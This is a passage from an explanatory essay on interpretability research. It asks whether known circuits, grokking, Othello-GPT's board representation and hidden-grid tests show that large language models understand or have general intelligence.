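Reasoning models can get around the limit by writing down what they have worked out and reading it back. The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models from the same families. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, which shows that they could learn the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a random walk, they usually recognised a grid. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The result still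 matters for the argument from circuits because it shows that a structure can be present in a model's activations yet explain little of what the model can do.

### How much of a large model the circuits cover

The most detailed accounts of production models come from attribution graphs. Each graph covers only one prompt and the choice of one next token. Even for that choice, it takes attention patterns as given and relies on an imperfect replacement model.

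The circuits discussed so far account for things like adding two numbers, choosing between "is" and "are", and ending a line at the right width. In research mathematics, among the most impressive things current models do, a proof may take many thousands of tokens of written reasoning, with false starts and changes of plan. A circuit for addition might contribute to some steps, but no one would expect it to account for the proof. Even a perfect graph for each token would not explain how the model chose its approach or recognised that an argument had failed, because those decisions extend over long stretches of text.

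The circuits found so far explain a small and unmeasured share of what large models can do. Researchers also tend to choose behaviours that look simple enough to trace, so the known circuits may not be typical of the rest. These gaps are not evidence against the abilities themselves, since a model can prove a theorem even if no one can trace how it did so.

### Principled and shallow mechanisms side by side

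*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) offers one way to interpret this mixed evidence, a philosophical account that distinguishes three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature links the different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude does. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces memorised facts with the rule behind them.

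The main example given of a network moving from memorisation towards general principles is grokking, which a researcher discovered after leaving a training run going over a holiday. For a long time the network seemed only to memorise its training examples, then it abruptly began to get new ones right. Such transitions usually make a network simpler, as measured by how much information is needed to describe it. There is no obvious reason why a network that only accumulated statistics would change in this way.

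Beckmann and Queloz think the higher levels work alongside the lower ones rather than replacing them. A model can retrieve a memorised phrase, apply a rough heuristic and run a principled circuit in parallel, which they consider a real difference from human thinking. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a particular task in a particular model, rather than whether language models understand. This fits the evidence well. Othello-GPT represents the board accurately, but it also has neurons that respond to the move number. However, the top level, principled circuits, has the least support in general-purpose models. Grokking is best documented in small networks trained on simple problems, and researchers studying arithmetic in Llama 3 found many small contributions to the answer and no compact rule.

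Public debate often conflates two conclusions that the evidence supports to very different degrees. The first is that language models do more than reproduce surface statistics. Beckmann and Queloz describe the opposing view as the claim that models rely *entirely* on shallow patterns, so one clear exception refutes it. Othello-GPT is one exception. When its internal representation of the board is edited, it predicts moves that are legal on the edited board, even for positions that legal play can't reach. The line-width mechanism is another exception, in a general-purpose model. A sceptic can reply that a large set of local rules still counts as statistics, but that is a much weaker position.

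These circuits don't establish that a model has general intelligence, because a system can model one domain accurately and have no ability outside it. An ordinary chess program stores the board without error, updates it by the exact rules and uses it to choose every move, but it can only play chess. To connect the circuits to general ability, researchers would have to show that the circuits carry over to unfamiliar tasks, or that similar ones account for much of what a large model does. The hidden-grid experiments give reason to doubt that they carry over, and there is not yet even a rough estimate of how much similar circuits account for.
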